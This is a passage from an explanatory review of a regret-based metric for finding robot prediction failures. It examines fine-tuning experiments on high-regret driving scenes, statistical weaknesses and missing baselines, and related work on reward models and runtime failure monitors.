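| The person would block its goal | The prediction was wrong and the robot collided with them | 0.307 |

As it should, the metric clearly separates the collision from the other two interactions and scores the harmless error no worse than the correct prediction. The small difference between those two scores probably means nothing, because a share estimated from 50 samples, as in the invented example, has a standard error of about 0.06, more than twice the difference. Three interactions can show that the calculation works on a physical robot, but not how often the metric would miss a collision or flag a harmless encounter.

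Without a reward function, the score depends on how common a path was in the training examples, whether or not it was good. If the rules had made the robot carry on towards the person 80 percent of the time, the planner would give collisions a high probability and the metric would give them low regret. A generative planner saves engineers from writing a reward function, but they must choose examples in which good behaviour is much more common than bad.

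An appendix applies the same idea to a faulty sensor, with no people involved. A simulated robot heads for one flag, or for another if its sensor detects an obstacle. Regret was low in the two runs where the sensor worked and much higher in the two where it failed, once by missing a real obstacle and once by reporting one that wasn't there. The metric is therefore more widely useful, but an engineer can't tell from a high score whether to fix the predictor or the sensor.

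### Cut-offs, unfamiliar behaviour and tracking errors

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the cut-off for high regret by hand. They used the roughly one-fifth of scenes with the highest regret, partly because they had so few scenes. A fixed share always labels some scenes as failures, even if the car drove almost perfectly, and the share worth examining should shrink as the predictor improves. They reply that an engineer can start from the top of the ranking and stop when the scenes no longer look like failures, which is much less work than watching every scene.

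Each new robot would need that inspection, because a threshold set for one doesn't carry over to another. In the preprint, the car's average regret was 0.034 in the held-out high-regret scenes and 0.006 in the others. The LoCoBot's regret was 0.053 when nothing went wrong. A threshold that separates the car's high-regret scenes from the others would label all three of the LoCoBot's interactions as failures, even though every score lies between 0 and 1.

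Their second limit is that the probability estimates become poor when a situation is far from the training data. If the person does something that hardly appears in the planner's samples, the formula divides one tiny, uncertain number by another. This weakness matters because a predictor is also most likely to fail on unfamiliar behaviour. A planner with a reward function avoids this problem because it can compute a reward for any recorded movement, however unusual.

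The third limit is tracking error. The metric assumes the logged positions are correct. In a simulator they are exact, but a robot on the road must estimate them from its sensors. If the log places the cyclist half a metre too close to the car, a safe pass may look like a near-collision and get a high regret.

Errors of this kind are common in driving data. When Xu and colleagues checked the original recordings, 12 percent of the vehicles in nuScenes appeared to crash or leave the road, mostly because the hand-drawn boxes marking their positions were imprecise. The figure was 18 percent in a second dataset, which software had labelled automatically, as a robot would have to label its own logs.

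## Does retraining on high-regret data make the robot safer?

Nakamura and colleagues used their ranking of bad scenes to fine-tune the car's predictor, training the existing model further on a small, chosen set of data. They then tested the car in the simulator again with the same planner and measured how it drove.

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy held out 20 of the 96 scenes for testing, 3 high-regret and 17 low-regret. From the other 76, they made four training sets: the 17 high-regret scenes, 17 of the 59 low-regret scenes, 17 scenes drawn at random, and all 76. They fine-tuned the predictor on each set three times, with a different random seed each time. Each run went through its training set 25 times and updated only 1.5 million of the predictor's 17.7 million parameters, all in the part that generates future paths.

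The simulated traffic again reacted to the car during the tests. Collision cost is the total penalty for collisions over a scene. Collision severity divides that total by the number of frames in collision, which separates driving through a stopped vehicle from standing bumper to bumper in a queue. These are the averages for the three high-regret test scenes, with the standard deviation across seeds after each collision cost:

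| Training set | Collision cost | Collision severity | Generalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base predictor) | 10.829 | 0.848 | 0.034 |
| 17 low-regret scenes | 7.489 ± 0.408 | 0.794 | 0.019 |
| 17 random scenes | 7.209 ± 0.883 | 0.743 | 0.016 |
| 17 high-regret scenes | 3.763 ± 0.965 | 0.588 | 0.016 |
| All 76 scenes | 1.176 ± 0.775 | 0.377 | 0.013 |

After training on high-regret scenes, the car's collision cost was about half what it was after training on the same number of random scenes. A t-test on the three seeds gives a p-value of about 0.01, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the difference. This is the best evidence in the study that regret identifies useful training data.

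The results are less favourable on the study's own metric. Retraining on random scenes lowered average regret to 0.016, the same as retraining on high-regret scenes. One reason may be that generalized regret levels off for bad actions, so a car that hits a truck more gently can have a much lower collision cost but almost the same regret. If so, generalized regret is better suited to choosing training scenes than to measuring whether the training worked.

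### Is a fifth of the data as good as all of it?

Fine-tuning on high-regret data, 23 percent of the total, cut collision cost by 65 percent, while fine-tuning on the full dataset cut it by 89 percent. The car's remaining collision cost was therefore about three times as high after high-regret training. Chance variation between seeds would not easily explain this difference (p is about 0.02). In the abstract, Nakamura and colleagues describe fine-tuning on high-regret data as "competitive" with using the full dataset, which is too generous for collisions.

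The evidence better supports a claim about efficiency. Retraining on the high-regret set, which had 22 percent of the scenes, achieved 73 percent of the reduction in collision cost that came from retraining on the full set. A random set of the same size achieved 38 percent, so only part of the efficiency comes from choosing scenes by regret.

The model fine-tuned on the full set may also have benefited from more training. Both sets were run through 25 times, so training on 76 scenes involved about four and a half times as many updates as training on 17, and it took about 7 hours instead of 1.5. Fine-tuning on the high-regret scenes for 7 hours would show how much of the gap is due to the extra scenes and how much to the extra updates.

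Collision cost fell by a further two thirds when 59 low-regret scenes were added to the 17 high-regret ones. If the extra scenes caused that drop, the result seems to count against the argument that irrelevant scenes waste a predictor's limited capacity. But Nakamura and colleagues point out that their dataset is so small that the predictor could memorise all of it, so the experiment can't test what happens when capacity runs out. Testing that would take a dataset closer to the logs of a whole fleet.

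Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy also conclude that the "very presence" of high-regret data strongly predicts improvement. The result for the random set casts doubt on this. A random draw of 17 from the 76 scenes would include about four high-regret scenes on average, while the low-regret set included none, yet retraining on either set led to almost the same collision cost. Only the set of 17 high-regret scenes made a clear difference.

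Nakamura and colleagues give the size of the training sets as 20 scenes in the published paper and 17 on the project website. Seventeen must be right for the high-regret set, because they found 20 high-regret scenes and held out three for testing. Seventeen of 76 is 22.4 percent, close to the reported 23 percent.

### Did ordinary driving improve too?

In the 17 low-regret test scenes, high-regret training slightly reduced collision cost, from 0.411 to 0.397, but severity rose from 0.051 to 0.062 and regret stayed at 0.006. Both changes are too small to mean much. These results do not support Nakamura and colleagues' statement that the training reduced all three measures in both kinds of test scene.

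The claim fits a single-seed result in the first preprint, in which cost fell to 0.347, severity to 0.039 and regret to 0.005. When the results were averaged over three seeds, most of the improvement disappeared and severity rose instead of falling. The main result, for the high-regret scenes, changed less. Collision cost in those scenes was 4.286 in the single run and 3.763 in the later average.

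The absence of clear harm is still a useful finding, because training a predictor only on encounters that went badly could make it predict collisions everywhere and make the car overly cautious. The planner's reward includes distance travelled, so needless stopping should have raised the regret, but the regret did not rise.

Training on the full dataset did no clear harm in the low-regret scenes either. Collision cost there was 0.486, higher than the base predictor's 0.411 but within the variation between seeds. Over all 20 test scenes, weighted equally, the average collision cost works out at 1.97 for the base predictor, 0.90 after high-regret training and 0.59 after training on everything. Using all the data would therefore have been the better choice for an engineer who had the 7 hours it took.

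Retraining on low-regret data gave the worst result in the low-regret test scenes, a collision cost of 0.670. This is odd, since those training scenes most resembled the test scenes. Perhaps a predictor trained only on encounters that ended well learns to expect other drivers to make way. The result may also come from one bad run, because the severity, 0.354, has a standard deviation of 0.493.

The standard deviation printed for the high-regret set's collision cost, 0.814, must be wrong. The average cost is 0.397, and three costs with that average can't have a standard deviation above 0.69 unless one of them is negative.

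### More accurate forecasts

Nakamura and colleagues also measured each predictor's ADE in open-loop tests:

| Training set | ADE, nuScenes | ADE, high-regret scenes | ADE, low-regret scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base predictor) | 0.371 | 0.639 | 0.610 |
| 17 low-regret scenes | 0.353 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 17 random scenes | 0.315 | 0.366 | 0.382 |
| 17 high-regret scenes | 0.327 | 0.333 | 0.366 |
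| All 76 scenes | 0.297 | 0.326 | 0.340 |

Most of the improvement came from training on any simulated driving, whether or not it was high-regret. On the high-regret scenes, fine-tuning on low-regret data reduced ADE by 83 percent as much as fine-tuning on high-regret data. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a predictor can learn from even a few scenes how the simulator's vehicles differ from human drivers. These figures make the fine-tuned predictors look slightly better than they are, because each comes from the best of three seeds, chosen by its error on the same high-regret test scenes.

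The study's third main finding is that open-loop accuracy and closed-loop driving are correlated only in high-regret scenes. In those scenes, the five predictors rank in the same order by ADE and by collision cost. In low-regret scenes, the rank correlation is only 0.2. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to the greater interaction in high-regret scenes, which makes the predictor's accuracy affect the planner more.

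That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that collision cost in the low-regret scenes was below 0.7 with every predictor, which left very little variation for accuracy to explain. With only five predictors, a change in one result could also change the correlation in either group a lot.

Even in the high-regret scenes, the change in ADE was a poor indicator of how much collision cost improved. Retraining on the low-regret set cut ADE by 0.253 metres and collision cost by 3.3. Retraining on the full set instead of the high-regret set cut ADE by only 0.007 metres, but it cut collision cost by 2.6, or two-thirds.

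### A predictor trained never to expect a crash

The training penalty mattered as well as the choice of scenes. When Nakamura and colleagues first trained the predictor, they gave it the car's path and penalised it if its forecast for another vehicle ran into that path. This makes sense for recordings of human drivers, who seldom crash. But in most of the high-regret scenes the car collided with something, so an accurate forecast would incur the penalty.

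They therefore dropped the collision penalty during fine-tuning, along with a diversity term that encourages varied forecasts. An appendix gives the results of keeping these terms, apparently with one seed each. All three runs used high-regret training data, and the figures are for the high-regret test scenes:

| Terms kept during fine-tuning | Collision cost | Collision severity | Generalized regret |
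|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty and diversity term | 14.505 | 0.960 | 0.048 |
| Diversity term only | 7.477 | 0.654 | 0.014 |
| Neither | 4.286 | 0.690 | 0.014 |

With both terms in place, the car did worse than with the base predictor, whose collision cost was 10.829. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the predictor could not learn from the new scenes because the penalty discouraged forecasts of the collisions in them. Retraining on any robot's failures could run into the same problem, since a rule that suits good driving may stop a model from learning what bad driving leads to.

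The penalty may also have helped to cause the original failures. Training a predictor never to forecast a collision encourages it to forecast that a stranded truck will move when the planner evaluates driving towards it. This is one of the mistakes the metric found. Nakamura and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such predictors can be too optimistic about a robot's influence on others.

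A simple check would be to fine-tune the base predictor on its original nuScenes data without the two terms. If collision cost fell, some of the failures would have come from the training method and not from a lack of high-regret examples. It would also give a fairer baseline, because the base predictor differs from the fine-tuned ones in both data and training terms. The comparison among the four training sets does not have this problem, since fine-tuning dropped the same terms for all four.

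Dropping the diversity term as well lowered collision cost from 7.477 to 4.286. This is evidence against the view of Da and colleagues that a good predictor should capture every direction in which a neighbour might move, but it is weak because there was only one run per row and three test scenes.

### Which comparisons are missing?

The central claim is that regret finds better training data than average displacement error (ADE) does. Nakamura and colleagues did not test this directly, which would have required fine-tuning on the 17 scenes with the highest ADE. They compared against random and low-regret scenes, which are easier to beat. The ADE and regret rankings overlapped so little that the two training sets would have been quite different, so the comparison would have been informative.

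A training set chosen by reward regret would have been less informative, because it would have shared nearly all its scenes with the generalized-regret set. Any difference in the results would probably have been noise.

The more worrying omission is a comparison with scenes chosen simply because the car collided. All 19 scenes that both kinds of regret selected include at least one moment of collision. A filter that kept scenes with collisions, or ranked them by collision cost, might have produced much the same training set without using candidate actions, probabilities or hindsight. Regret should do better than this filter where the robot drives badly without hitting anything, or where a collision was unavoidable. The fine-tuning experiment does not show whether either kind of scene makes useful training data.

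Nakamura and colleagues tried ranking scenes by their worst step instead of their average regret. In one run, collision cost in the high-regret scenes was 4.713, compared with 4.286 when ranking by average regret. That gap is smaller than the usual variation between seeds. Severity in the low-regret scenes was 0.093, up from 0.051 with the base predictor, so ranking by worst step offers no obvious advantage.

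Three high-regret test scenes are also a very small sample. The standard deviations measure how much the results vary between repeated training runs, but they don't measure how much the results would vary with other scenes. If one of the three scenes contained a very severe crash that high-regret training happened to fix, that scene could account for most of the improvement. Results for each scene would show whether it did.

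Scenes chosen because they went badly also tend to go better when repeated, even if nothing has changed, because the simulated traffic varies between runs. A car that hit someone by bad luck may miss them on the next run. The paper gives no standard deviation for the base predictor's results, so it is unclear whether they come from repeated runs or from the one run used to select the scenes. If they come from that one run, some of the fall from 10.829 to around 7 could be luck. But such luck would help all four training sets equally, so it can't explain why the high-regret set beat the random one.

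### Other uses and later work

Nakamura and colleagues suggest applying the metric to robots that handle objects alongside people, and to failures of perception as well as prediction. They note that engineers cannot readily apply it to existing recordings, because a scene's regret depends on the robot's planner. A team with a new planner would first have to run it, at least in simulation, to collect new logs.

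Little follow-up work has been published. The publication list of Bajcsy's group, the CMU Intent Lab, extends into 2026 but has no later title about the regret metric. Nakamura's later papers on the list are mostly about safety filters, which override a robot's action when it looks dangerous.

Other researchers have used related measures in scenes without people. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) tests world models, which are learned simulators that an agent uses for planning. For each situation, the researchers drew 300 candidate action sequences, took the one the model predicted to be best, and compared it with the best candidate in the true simulator. Models with similar one-step prediction errors had substantially different regret over five steps. Computing regret for a car in traffic requires holding other people's behaviour fixed, but this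 test needs no such assumption because the simulator can run every candidate.

In a second task by Wang and colleagues, an agent planned with noise in one number that affected which goal it headed for. It walked into a hazard in 35 of 240 attempts and ran out of time in 8. Whether it failed depended on whether the noise misled it when it had to choose. This supports scoring predictions by the decisions they affect, but neither study tests whether high-regret data is good for retraining.

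The original team's most closely related work concerns a different part of the robot. *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compares human judges with three learned reward models, which use video of a robot to score how well it did a task. The models ranked pairs of attempts as people did 72 to 77 percent of the time for picking up and placing objects, and 52 to 62 percent of the time for tool use, where guessing would give 50 percent. In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models still gave it high rewards.

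Tian and colleagues then gave one model examples of failure as part of its input, without retraining it. Written descriptions of failures barely helped. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8 percent on the simpler tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for those failures raised it by about 10 percent even on the hardest tasks. These results agree with the idea that failures are especially informative, but the failures came from attempts that human evaluators had already scored, and were not found using regret.

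Their results also suggest a risk in computing regret with a learned reward model. If the model gives a high reward to a robot that knocks over a bowl, the robot's regret will be low and the failure won't be included in the training set. The driving experiments avoided this risk because people wrote the car's reward by hand.

Nakamura and colleagues also propose using high-regret scenes to build runtime monitors, which would warn of a harmful prediction error while the robot is still acting. Because regret is known only in hindsight, the monitor would have to learn which situations tend to lead to high regret.

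Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, used no examples of failure, arguing that failures are dangerous to collect and too varied to cover. Their system, FIPER, checks whether the robot's observations look unfamiliar and whether its planned actions are scattered among many possibilities. It raises an alarm only if both signals stay high over a short period. They set the thresholds using 10 to 50 successful runs.

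Across five object-handling tasks, FIPER caught about 91 percent of failures, doing so on average 30 percent of the way through the time allowed. It also raised false alarms in about 35 percent of successful runs. With stricter thresholds that come with a guarantee about false alarms, it caught 72 percent of failures and wrongly flagged 16 percent of successful runs.

A monitor trained on high-regret scenes might catch a type of failure that FIPER would miss. If the predictor assigns a high probability to a stranded truck moving, the car's plans may all be similar, and FIPER would detect no uncertainty. A monitor trained on similar scenes could flag the situation, though it might miss kinds of failure absent from its training data. It would also need new labels whenever engineers changed the planner.
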